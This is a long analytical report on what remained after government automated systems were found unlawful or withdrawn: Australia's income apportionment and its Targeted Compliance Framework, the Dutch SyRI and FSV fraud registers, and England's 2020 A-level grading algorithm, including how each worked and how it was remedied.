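The courts considered the question in the case of Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker who received youth allowance in 2014–15. He had reported his pay after tax instead of before, and his weekly payslips showed his hours but not which days he worked. He argued that the agency could not count income at all if it could not establish when he had earned it. The Full Court of the Federal Court rejected this argument by two judges to one in July 2025, according to a filing published by the High Court of Australia (2026).

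The government acknowledged in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* that apportionment had been unlawful. It called the practice a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" and said it had saved recipients paperwork. It also put the median affected debt at A$330 and noted that the practice had not left everyone worse off.

Parliament then changed the law retrospectively. The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) validates past decisions that would have been invalid only because officials had apportioned income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. It took effect on 5 December 2025, while Chaplin's final appeal was pending.

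In June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed that appeal. The court held in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) that when officials know a person received income but not when the person earned it, they must count it in the period it was received. This gave the agency a lawful way to handle an unclear payslip under the old rules, but it was different from the method the agency had used for decades. Chaplin's debt was A$806.16.

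People with affected debts can apply for a one-off payment. *Australian Government*, a guide from the Tasmanian Council of Social Service (TasCOSS), lists the payment for a debt under A$200 as the full amount of the debt. Larger debts qualify for A$200 if they are no more than A$1,999, A$400 if they are no more than A$4,999, and A$600 above that. Someone with the median debt of A$330 would get A$200. Applications close on 29 January 2027, and anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue.

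Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* covers debt periods from September 2003, although the validating law applies from 1991. It excludes anyone convicted of fraud related to the debt. As part of the same package, the government said it would waive about 1.2 million small debts.

This remedy is much weaker than the Robodebt refunds, which repaid averaged debts in full. One argument for the difference is that most apportioned debts were based on some evidence of income, and recalculating them might have raised some. But the law also confirms debts that were too high, and only people who apply get a payment.

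### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for not doing so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, mostly through outside employment service providers, while Services Australia decides the heavier penalties.

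Largely automated software tracks each person's demerits. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can manage the requirements, the person enters a penalty zone. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them a week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

Until April 2022 the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The unchanged software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, and nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these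 cancellations were unlawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 payment cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but only about 16 percent of people using the provider-run service. About a quarter of those who lost payments had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness.

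A human official took part in each of these decisions, unlike many of those made under Robodebt. The official decided whether there was an excuse, and the software determined the penalty from that answer alone. Including a person in an automated process is therefore not enough if the process leaves out the decision that the law requires.

The error began while DEWR was drafting the amendment. The department said it had intended the new wording to reflect existing practice, so it planned no changes to its systems. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process the software handled, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers told the investigation that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

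Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and called it "critically important" to discuss the draft. DEWR replied that policies and processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the fault because they focused on whether staff had made individual decisions properly. The Ombudsman could not establish that the software tests checked the system against the law as well as the department's own business rules.

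Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, two months after the royal commission's report, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought the March draft gave the department enough reason to act. In the Ombudsman's view, the department had made job seekers bear the risk of a mistake.

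Even then, the software cancelled payments for another 45 people under a rule about reconnecting with employment services. DEWR did not pause that rule until 24 September 2024. DEWR had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the software, and in 2025 Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It found that repeated changes had made the system increasingly unstable.

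The 964 people may be a small part of the total. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that the government unlawfully cancelled payments for about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024, as The Point (2026) reports. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about the reconnection rule but has not found unlawful cancellations on that scale.

### Compensation and the return of penalties

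By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman did not consider the process fair, because anyone who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove losses that the agency's error had caused. As with apportionment, the people affected had to do much of the work of correcting the error. Since October 2026, DEWR has been using its own data to find people who are likely to be eligible and inviting them to claim.

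On 4 August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced a partial resumption in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Two powers returned on 26 October: cancelling payments when someone does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspending them when someone refuses suitable work. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful remain on hold, and Duggan expects them to resume in early 2027, once the department has put safeguards in place. The government has committed to human involvement in key decisions.

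Welfare groups that advise DEWR on the framework opposed the restart. In their statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. There were more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in a single year before the pause. The groups also noted that automated payment suspensions had continued throughout the pause.

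The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias, but the framework was still a draft in October 2026. The department had drafted one earlier and put it aside after the royal commission reported, so that the framework would be consistent with a government-wide approach to automation, which the commission had recommended. The Ombudsman said DEWR could have adopted the framework and revised it later. The department consulted the public in September 2026.

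### Did these failings come from Robodebt?

Income apportionment was in use by 2003 at the latest, 12 years before Robodebt's pilot, so Robodebt cannot have created it. None of the evidence links the compliance framework's fault to Robodebt either. DEWR did not run Robodebt, and its error arose from a misunderstood amendment. All three cases involved Services Australia, but they also involved complicated benefit rules and a split between the department that writes policy and the agency that carries it out. Those conditions could produce similar mistakes even if no habit passed from one scheme to the next.

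The two cases are better evidence of whether agencies learned. In both, agencies were slow to settle legal advice and slow to tell the Ombudsman about a problem that affected large numbers of people. Much of the delay over apportionment came before the commission reported in July 2023, so it cannot show that officials ignored the report. The compliance framework is a stronger test, because DEWR took almost ten months to decide what to do after the commission had described the harm caused by delay. But both cases were investigated because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how carefully agencies run their other automated systems.

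Services Australia did change some of its behaviour. In 2019 it had kept collecting Robodebts while staff sorted them, but when it later came to doubt apportionment, it stopped deciding reviews that depended on that method. The pause left recipients waiting, and by August 2023 about 20,000 requests for a review or an explanation were on hold, many for more than two years.

Services Australia has adopted an automation strategy for 2025–27 that requires legal checks at several stages of a project, and has committed to reviewing its older automated processes. DEWR now requires all staff to complete annual training in lawful decision-making, and says it will restart each penalty only after testing the system against the law. These are sensible responses to what went wrong in 2022, but it is too early to tell whether they will help detect the next error sooner.

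### "Robodebt" as an accusation

Critics have also used Robodebt's name against later automation. In November 2026 they applied it to the Australian Taxation Office, which had been sending employers "nudge" letters about unpaid superannuation, the retirement contributions that employers must make for their staff. Lauer (2026), in *Property Buzz*, introduced a podcast on 13 November about whether the country was heading for another Robodebt, this time targeting small businesses. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*, reports that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed four days later that the tax office had paused the letters while it improved its processes.

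The dates suggest that the comparison added pressure, but they do not prove that it caused the pause. The pause also does not show that the letters were wrong. The tax office had a real problem. By its figures, employers fail to pay more than A$7 billion of about A$120 billion in superannuation each year.

Earlier that month the tax office had also said that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe. *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that a tax specialist had questioned how the office could issue more than 84,000 director penalty notices in a single year. These notices can make company directors personally liable for unpaid tax. Robodebt's central calculation was simple arithmetic, so the office's answer does not settle whether the notices are comparable. The comparison depends on whether the office had good evidence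 for each demand and whether the recipient could easily correct a mistake.

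## What continued after the Dutch stopped SyRI and the tax fraud list?

Robodebt's targets learned by letter that the government thought they owed money, but two Dutch systems recorded suspicions about people who mostly never found out. Both systems ended in February 2020. On 5 February, a court struck down the rules behind SyRI, which linked agencies' records to look for fraud. On 27 February, the tax administration switched off the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), an internal fraud list, after journalists had asked about it.

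### How SyRI selected people

SyRI picked out people and companies worth investigating by comparing records that public bodies already held. Municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax administration, the immigration service and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate could take part. Two or more of them formed a partnership for a project and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for it.

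The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A project went through four steps:

1. The agencies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It combined the files and pseudonymised them, which means that it replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. A separate key file recorded which code belonged to whom.
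2. Software checked the coded records against a risk model made up of indicators chosen in advance. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and rarer indicators generally added more. A total below a fixed cut-off produced no hit.
3. The foundation used the key to restore the identities behind the possible hits and sent those cases to an analysis unit at the inspectorate. It then had four weeks to destroy its remaining files.
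4. The analysts removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report on each of these, and officials had to destroy the data on everyone else within four weeks of the analysis.

The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a person having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time.

A risk report marked someone as worth investigating. It did not establish fraud, and agencies could not impose a penalty based on it alone. The agencies in the project received it, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The minister could keep it in a register for up to two years. Agencies had to report what came of it within 20 months of the project's start, and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response. Nobody had to inform the person, who could find out only if they asked to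 see the register or an investigation followed.

### Why the court struck it down

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only on a legal basis and only as far as necessary for certain aims, one of which is the country's economic well-being. The court agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it. It cited undisputed estimates that welfare fraud alone came to between half a billion and one billion euros a year. The remaining question was whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy.

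The court ruled against SyRI mainly because hardly anyone outside the system could check it. The government kept secret the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project so that people could not adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but gave the judges no way to verify this. People also could not contest a risk report they did not know about.

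Because of the secrecy, the court also could not tell whether SyRI's safeguards were enough to prevent discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

The other main fault was that nobody independent checked a project before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and nobody outside the project assessed the combined effect of linking the data. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in finding fraud.

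The orders were much narrower than the claimants had wanted. The court removed the binding effect of Section 65 of the SUWI Act (the law on the work and income agencies), which authorised SyRI, and of the detailed rules in a decree. It left in force Section 64, which obliges agencies in an anti-fraud partnership to give each other the data they need. It did not find risk profiles unlawful in themselves, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted comparisons of a limited set of data on objective grounds. It also refused to order the government to disclose the risk models from two projects.

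The court also refused the claimants' request to have all personal data gathered for SyRI destroyed, because the request was too general and depended too much on individual circumstances for a collective case. The refusal did not make it lawful to keep the data, but the deletion deadlines were in the provisions that had just lost their binding effect, so the main remaining limit was general data protection law. The last two SyRI projects that the court listed dated from 2018, so most of their data should have been deleted by the end of 2020 under the original deadlines. The judgment cannot show whether officials met those deadlines.

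### What the ruling left in place

Much of what remained was older than SyRI. Dutch agencies had agreed in 2003 to set up joint intervention teams against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. A project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, compared water consumption with the registered living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised this, investigators linked the records in a closed environment known as the "black box" until 2010.

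The teams carried out 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, of which only 22 used SyRI or its precursors. The court knew of five further SyRI projects after SyRI got its own legislation. Most of the teams' work therefore never depended on SyRI. In a typical neighbourhood project, investigators checked several addresses in one district for fraud and offered care to residents who had been avoiding it. The ruling did not forbid such projects, but that alone does not show how many took place after 2020.

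SyRI did not create these teams, their neighbourhood approach or the aim of linking data to find fraud, so they are not residue of it. Section 64 is closer to residue, because the court treated it as part of the legislation that regulated SyRI, and it survived as a standing duty to exchange data. Agencies lost the power to pool their records with the minister for secret scoring, but they could still compare records with each other.

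### The law on data processing by partnerships

Four years later, parliament gave a different group of partnerships a firmer legal basis for sharing data. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch) covers four partnerships that existed before the law: the Care and Safety Houses, the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, the Financial Expertise Centre, and the Infobox for Criminal and Unexplained Wealth.

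According to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden WGS deel 1*, the bill changed so much during its passage that the data protection authority, the human rights board and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, all had to review it again. Because of the data protection authority's opinion, the Senate asked the Council of State for further advice, and the Council concluded that the latest changes largely met its requirements. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

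The government presents the law as setting limits as well as granting powers. Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes strict conditions for processing information about organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. According to the government, unclear rules had left information fragmented and staff unsure what they could do with it. The law also requires partnerships to notify people when they exchange data about them, with some exceptions. The justice minister assured senators that these exceptions would not become the norm, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. A companion act, published in Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024* (2024), requires the government to involve parliament before bringing other partnerships under the law.

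Opponents of the law included the trade union FNV and the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits. Both had taken part in the case against SyRI. Computable reports that they feared the law would lead to new scandals like the one over childcare benefits, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The data protection authority had opposed several drafts of the law.

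The critics have a point about the method, because the law again lets public bodies combine data that each collected for its own purposes. It also covers exchanges with private companies such as banks. The partnerships can also take on more participants. On the day the law took effect, a separate decree, published in Staatsblad (2025), brought into force rules naming additional participants in two of the four partnerships.

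But the WGS did not revive SyRI. The intervention teams are not among the four partnerships, and they did not need the new law because Section 64 still applied to them. The ruling did not rule out a law like the WGS, since the court had objected to missing safeguards, not to linking data as such. Notification answers one of the court's objections if the exceptions stay rare. The WGS has been in force for less than two years, and neither the government's description nor the critics' fears are evidence of how the partnerships use it.

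### Who was on the tax administration's fraud list

FSV was a database and did no scoring of its own. From November 2013, tax officials used it to store "signals", meaning reports of possible or established tax and benefits fraud. The most detailed account of its contents is *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority obtained a copy of the database and counted 542,284 signals about at least 244,273 people and many businesses.

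| Kind of signal | Number | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud in tax returns or benefit applications | 386,475 | Selection rules run by the tax administration |
| Projects and other signals | 63,340 | Police reports, among others |
| Tips and reports | 46,734 | The public, police and other agencies |
| Requests for information | 45,735 | Municipalities, prosecutors and other public bodies |

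Most entries began with software that used selection rules to pick out tax returns with irregular deductions, for example for health costs, gifts or alimony. Until early 2018, staff uploaded all the selected income tax returns in bulk. They also entered tips from the public. One official told the authority that when someone wrote in about a neighbour's big car, staff thought the tip was untrue nine times out of ten but registered it anyway.

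Even a question from another agency could put someone on the list. If a municipality asked about the finances of a person on social assistance, tax officials could store the request as a signal. In an internal assessment, the tax administration justified this by saying that, in its experience, many people other agencies asked about also deserved its attention. The authority estimated that about 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud.

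### How a suspicion became a label

Many people on the list were labelled "fraud" although nobody had established that they had committed it. When staff uploaded selected returns in bulk, they ticked the fraud box by default. An employee explained that about 80 percent of the returns the team examined needed correcting, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. Staff had also assumed that nobody would act on the tick. In the largest category, almost 47 percent of the entries had the fraud box ticked.

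The benefits directorate recorded the results of its investigations in FSV, but the two directorates that handled private taxpayers and small businesses generally did not. When those two investigated a suspicion and rejected it, the next official who searched for the person's name usually still saw it listed as a suspicion.

Signals could also reinforce each other. Whenever an official added one, the software showed how many others there were for the same citizen service number. According to the internal assessment, one signal meant little but two could be a reason to investigate. Some front-desk staff could see only whether a number was on the list, not why, so they could not tell a police finding from a neighbour's tip or a routine inquiry.

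Part of the tax fraud list, FSV, came from an older application called Dagboek PIT. When FSV replaced it, staff copied the old records across. By the end of 2012, before FSV existed, these already included 215,686 signals, a few from as early as 2000. The finance ministry later acknowledged that the origin of roughly 100,000 registrations from older applications could no longer be traced.

Suspicions recorded in FSV, the tax fraud list, may also have influenced a risk model. From 2013 to 2019 the tax administration used a self-learning algorithm, which adjusts itself as it processes more cases, to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. Frimpong notes that it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Ministers told parliament that FSV had been used for the "initial filling" of the benefits risk model in 2013, so old and unproven suspicions could have affected which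 families the model selected. FSV also stored the results of algorithms that looked for benefit fraud, so a suspicion could pass from the list to the model and back. The ministers' statement to parliament did not include how much weight the model gave to the FSV data, or for how long.

### How far the list spread

About 560 employees received access to FSV in its first two months. By May 2019 more than 5,000 had it, because managers had included it in the standard permissions for many jobs. Managers then decided that only about 1,300 needed it. They enforced this by adding a "2" to the application's internal web address and giving the new address only to approved staff. They planned to withdraw the other permissions later, but nobody did. On the day FSV was switched off, 5,123 employees still had an active authorisation.

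Staff also exported information from FSV to spreadsheets. Four of the nine user types could export signals to Excel, and no rules governed what they did with the files. In FSV's last year, staff used the export function an average of 3.4 times per working day. One office circulated a monthly list of new signals, and the benefits directorate sent debt collectors the names of people who had misused benefits. A benefits employee exported every benefits signal for 2016–2020 so that an analyst without access to FSV could look people up.

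The software's logs recorded which screen an employee had opened, but not which person's record they had viewed, changed or exported, so no later investigation could use the logs to trace where the information had gone.

The documented spread of FSV information outside the tax administration is small. According to the tax administration's own *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024), a search of mailboxes found 300 disclosures of information from or about FSV, naming 510 people. The recipients reported that they had not used the information in any way that affected those people, and the tax administration asked them to delete it. The search could not cover telephone calls.

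In June 2023 the tax administration opened a hotline for people who suspected that it had passed on their FSV data. By the end of January 2024 it had received 506 reports, often from people who had been refused help with debts or checked unusually closely by another organisation. The tax administration found no sharing of FSV data in any of these cases, and attributed the suspicions to decisions that the other organisations had based on their own information. It did find one unlawful disclosure, unrelated to FSV.

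This is somewhat reassuring, but the method was weak. Privacy law barred the tax administration from asking other organisations about a person's FSV data, so each person had to ask to see their own file. If the person had not reported a result after 20 weeks, the tax administration closed the case. A file would also omit any unrecorded conversation and any data that the recipient had since deleted. The report accepts that it cannot completely rule out other disclosures.

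### Switching the list off

FSV went offline on 27 February 2020, almost two years after the tax administration learned of its problems. A quick privacy check in April 2018 found faults in its security, purpose and retention periods, and a fuller assessment in November 2019 concluded that it should be phased out. The responsible ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they had learned of FSV's existence only on 18 February 2020, because of questions that the news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw had sent on 10 February.

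On the same day, staff erased every signal dated before 2014, which was 52 percent of the total. They were applying a seven-year retention limit that the tax administration had never enforced while FSV was in use. The data protection authority used a backup to examine the list as it was before the deletion, but KPMG, an accounting firm hired by the finance ministry, worked from the cleaned version and arrived at different counts.

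The records also helped officials find tax returns that the administration might have selected because of people's personal characteristics. Officials started with 8,900 returns and searched FSV for similar cases, which raised the number to assess to 17,400, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. Deleting the records immediately and completely would have protected people from further use of the labels, but it would also have destroyed evidence of what had happened to them. Preserving a copy with restricted access avoids much of this conflict.

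The benefits directorate also kept a "supervision list" and an "exclusion list", separate from FSV. *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden*, a study of FSV's effects on people receiving benefits, examines how people got onto and off these lists, and cases where officials stopped a benefit outright. The trade publication Nextens reports that the consultancy PwC found about 55,000 owners of small and medium-sized businesses on the tax administration's lists. Some could have trouble getting a VAT number even if nobody had established fraud.

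In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax administration a record €3.7 million. The authority had found that no law permitted a register like FSV and that the tax administration did not need one to do its job. Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022) adds that the authority took into account the number of people affected, how long the violations had lasted, and the tax administration's earlier serious breaches of privacy law.

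### Payment plans and debt relief

The label did the most damage to some people who were already in debt. A person who has to repay benefits can ask for a payment plan based on what they can afford. Someone with several creditors can seek a voluntary settlement, in which the creditors agree to accept part of what they are owed. The finance ministry has acknowledged that the tax administration sometimes refused these requests automatically because the person was in FSV.

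The effects of such a refusal could outlast the list, because switching off FSV did not reopen the request. A voluntary settlement generally needs the main creditors to cooperate, so one agency's refusal could leave a person with all of their debts, including those owed to others. There is less evidence that labels stayed in people's files and caused new refusals. In 2023 Parliament asked for a plan to correct any municipal records that wrongly accused people of intent or gross negligence because of FSV data. By January 2024 the Belastingdienst had found no such case.

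A letter to the Tweede Kamer in May 2023 gave the results of the tax administration's own review of everyone on the list, by then 267,233 people.

| Result of the review | People |
|---|---|
| No effect found | 136,598 |
| An effect that the tax administration attributed to something other than FSV | 113,298 |
| An effect of being in FSV | 17,337 |

The last group included 3,837 cases involving payment plans or debt cancellation and 300 involving voluntary settlements. These people are a small part of the list, but the label had a concrete effect on them that could still be corrected.

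The middle group is harder to interpret. It includes cases where officials had corrected a person's tax return, and the tax administration considered that a sufficient explanation. But being in FSV could lead to closer checks. A correction may have been right but made only because the person was on the list, while someone with the same error who was not listed escaped notice. The figure of 17,337 therefore covers only the effects that the tax administration accepted were due to FSV, and the number of people it treated differently could be higher.

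### Why the two left different things behind

SyRI was designed to keep data only temporarily. Each project had an end date, most people's records were supposed to be destroyed within weeks, and a risk report expired after two years. The cooperation between agencies continued after SyRI was stopped, as did the legal basis for exchanging data, which the court had examined and allowed. FSV's records persisted because the software could not permanently erase a signal and because, for more than six years, its information had gone into other people's spreadsheets, models and decisions.

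The two systems also overlapped. FSV contained reports from the intervention teams' steering group and from Section 64 partnerships, the same network that could request SyRI projects. This does not prove that SyRI's risk reports ended up in FSV. But the two-year limit applied only to SyRI. If a partner passed on a suspicion by another route, a tax official could enter it in FSV, where it had no expiry date.

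The tax administration also kept its aim of registering suspicions centrally. It developed a temporary replacement, the Tijdelijke Signalenvoorziening. Computable reports that it shelved the replacement after the data protection authority advised that the processing was still not sufficiently lawful or transparent to the people concerned.

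## What remained of the A-level algorithm in the revised grades?

The Dutch tax administration could search its files for traces of FSV. The 2020 A-level algorithm left far less to search for, because the exam boards used it only once. The replacement grades remained. Teachers had chosen them expecting a formula to adjust them, so they may differ from the grades the same teachers would have given if they had expected no adjustment.

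### How the formula worked

After the government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, chose another way to grade pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted the grade they judged the pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam, and the pupil's rank among everyone to whom the school had given that grade.

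Ofqual wanted the ranking partly because research suggested that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades, which they tend to overestimate. The ranking also allowed the exam boards to move individual pupils up or down instead of whole groups. For each subject in each school, the boards then went through four steps:

1. They took the school's results from recent years and calculated the share of pupils who had reached each grade or better.
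2. They raised or lowered those shares if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. For A-levels, these were the GCSEs that pupils take at about 16.
3. They joined the school's rankings into one list and handed out grades from the top down, matching the shares as closely as possible.
4. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall standards in line with earlier years. Pupils closest to a boundary moved first.

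In the second step, the boards applied the formula P = c + r(q − p) to each grade separately. P is the share of 2020 pupils allowed that grade or better, and c is the share of past pupils who achieved it. The shares predicted from GCSE results using national patterns are q for the 2020 pupils and p for the past pupils. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, taken from whichever group had the lower proportion.

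Ofqual gives the example of a school where 42.7 percent of past pupils got a B or better. National patterns predicted 38.3 percent for those pupils and 43.7 percent for the 2020 group, and r was 0.89. The school's 2020 share was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 percent, so 17 of its 35 pupils got at least a B. The teachers' proposed grades affected this calculation only by helping to rank the pupils.

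Past results are weak evidence about a handful of pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. If the result was below 15, the exam boards also gave weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest classes they used those grades alone.

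### An example with five pupils

Suppose teachers propose the grades A, A, B, B and C for five pupils, but the school's past results allow only A, B, B, C and C. The table leaves out the national adjustment and the exception for small classes.

| Rank | Pupil | Teachers' grade | Grade from the formula | Grade after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amina | A | A | A |
| 2 | Ben | A | B | A |
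| 3 | Chloe | B | B | B |
| 4 | Daniel | B | C | B |
| 5 | Ella | C | C | C |

Ben and Daniel each lose a grade because their teachers ranked them below another pupil with the same proposed grade. If the teachers had ranked Ben first, Amina would have got the B. Ben and Amina might be almost equally good, but the school had to rank one above the other.

A real class of five would mostly have avoided this. If the school had 15 pupils in its past data, the harmonic mean of 5 and 15 would be 7.5, and under one of the settings Ofqual tested, the teachers' grades would have had three quarters of the weight. The example fits a larger class better, with each pupil representing ten.

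### What the reversal changed

One reason Ofqual did not simply accept the teachers' proposed A-level grades was that they would have raised results well above 2019 levels. In England, the share of grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. With the formula, the share at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual also pointed out that some schools had been more generous than others, which would be unfair to pupils at the stricter ones.

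The boards issued the grades calculated by the algorithm in England on 13 August 2020. A decision on 17 August gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. According to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021), most pupils received the teachers' grade, and a small number kept a calculated grade because it was higher. Cambridge International (2020), which sets exams worldwide, adopted the same rule, also on 17 August.

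In larger classes, the formula had used the teachers' ranking and largely disregarded their grades. The reversal used those grades instead of the ranking, and nobody asked the schools to reconsider the grades first.

### The study in Bangladesh

Ehsan and colleagues argue that the algorithm continued to have effects after it was withdrawn, based on what people in Bangladesh told them. From July 2021 they formally interviewed 47 people (33 students and 14 teachers), 44 of them in two rounds. The first round mainly established what had happened. In the second, the researchers introduced the idea of an algorithmic imprint and asked people to reconsider the events in that light.

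Ehsan and colleagues write of the Ofqual algorithm, but most of the students in their study took Cambridge exams, and Cambridge had its own formula. Cambridge International's *Explaining our statistical standardisation process in more detail* (2020) describes a calculation based on a school's results in the previous three years and worldwide results in 2019, with no adjustment for pupils' earlier exams. The fewer past results a school had, the more the worldwide results counted. Under Ofqual's algorithm, a small class in England would largely have kept its teachers' grades, while the Cambridge formula moved the grades of a small school in Bangladesh towards the global average.

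The teachers' grades had a minor role in rounding. If the calculation gave a school 3.8 A*s, the school got four when its teachers had proposed six and three when they had proposed two. The highest-ranked pupils received them.

Teachers had to submit everything by mid-June, but the boards did not explain the formula until about the end of July. None of the interviewees had known that ties were banned mainly to suit the calculation. Every teacher the researchers asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking. The revision raised students' grades or left them unchanged.

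The interviews also suggest another way the algorithm could have affected the final grades. Many teachers assumed it would raise their estimates to make up for their habit of marking mock exams harshly. If a teacher submitted a harsh grade expecting the algorithm to correct it, the pupil would have been left with that grade after the reversal. Ehsan and colleagues do not report how many teachers did this.

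Some of the other problems came from the loss of the exams. Students in Bangladesh often do most of their preparation in the last month or two, so their earlier schoolwork was a poor guide to how they would have performed, and few of the schools in the study kept thorough records of it. For evidence, schools set online mock exams made up of years of old papers, and many students copied from the published answers. Any system of teacher grading would have needed evidence, with or without a formula.

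### Did the ranking change the grades?

Ehsan and colleagues interviewed only fourteen teachers, whom they reached through local contacts, mostly in Dhaka. The interviews began almost a year after the revision. When the researchers asked about grading, they told teachers that the algorithm had required the ranking, which encouraged them to see it as outside interference. The teachers also had reason to welcome that explanation, since their students had blamed them for the results. They could still be right, and a unanimous answer from experienced teachers deserves some weight. But the researchers do not report which grades would have been different, in which direction or by how much.

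The official procedure is also evidence against ranking having had a large effect on the grades. Cambridge International (2020) told schools to decide the grades first and then rank the pupils within each grade. A teacher who followed that order had settled the grades before ranking the pupils, although trying to separate two similar pupils might have led the teacher to reconsider their grades.

The ranking also did not hold grades down overall. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports that Cambridge found schools' predictions alone would have made about 20 percent of its International A-level grades A*, compared with an average of about 10 percent over the previous three years. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show what happened in Bangladesh, where harsh marking was common.

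### How English schools prepared for the formula

The best evidence that the algorithm changed teachers' grades comes from England, and it concerns schools' past results more than the ranking. For *Centre Judgements*, Holmes, Churchward and colleagues (2021) interviewed 54 teaching staff on behalf of Ofqual in late July and early August 2020. The A-level results were not yet out, so the staff described their decisions while they still expected the formula to apply. The reversal could not have influenced their accounts, and they were not responding to a theory of imprints.

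Some schools had ranked their pupils before giving them any grades. A head of department at a sixth-form college described ranking pupils first, then giving the top few As, the next few Bs and so on. A teacher at an independent school said the previous three years' results had allowed three A* grades among 20 pupils. For these pupils, their place in the ranking largely determined the grade the school submitted.

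More often, managers compared the proposed grades with past results and asked for changes. When they lowered grades, they usually chose the pupils at the bottom of the ranking within a grade. Some did this to keep the exam board from adjusting their results, and a few were reluctant to propose top grades for the same reason. One independent school gave its departments targets 15 percent below past results, expecting teachers to be generous and bring the numbers back up.

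In the example with five pupils, a cautious school might have submitted A, B, B, C and C in the first place. The formula would then have left those grades unchanged, so the reversal would not have raised them. Ben would still have a B and Daniel a C, whereas two pupils in the same position at a school that had submitted its teachers' original grades would have got an A and a B.

Expecting the formula to be applied could also make schools grade more generously. One further education teacher argued that optimistic grades did no harm, since the board would correct them if necessary. Other schools aimed slightly above their past results, hoping the board would tolerate a small rise. These grades also stood after the reversal, so pupils' results still reflected their schools' different guesses about a calculation that no longer applied.

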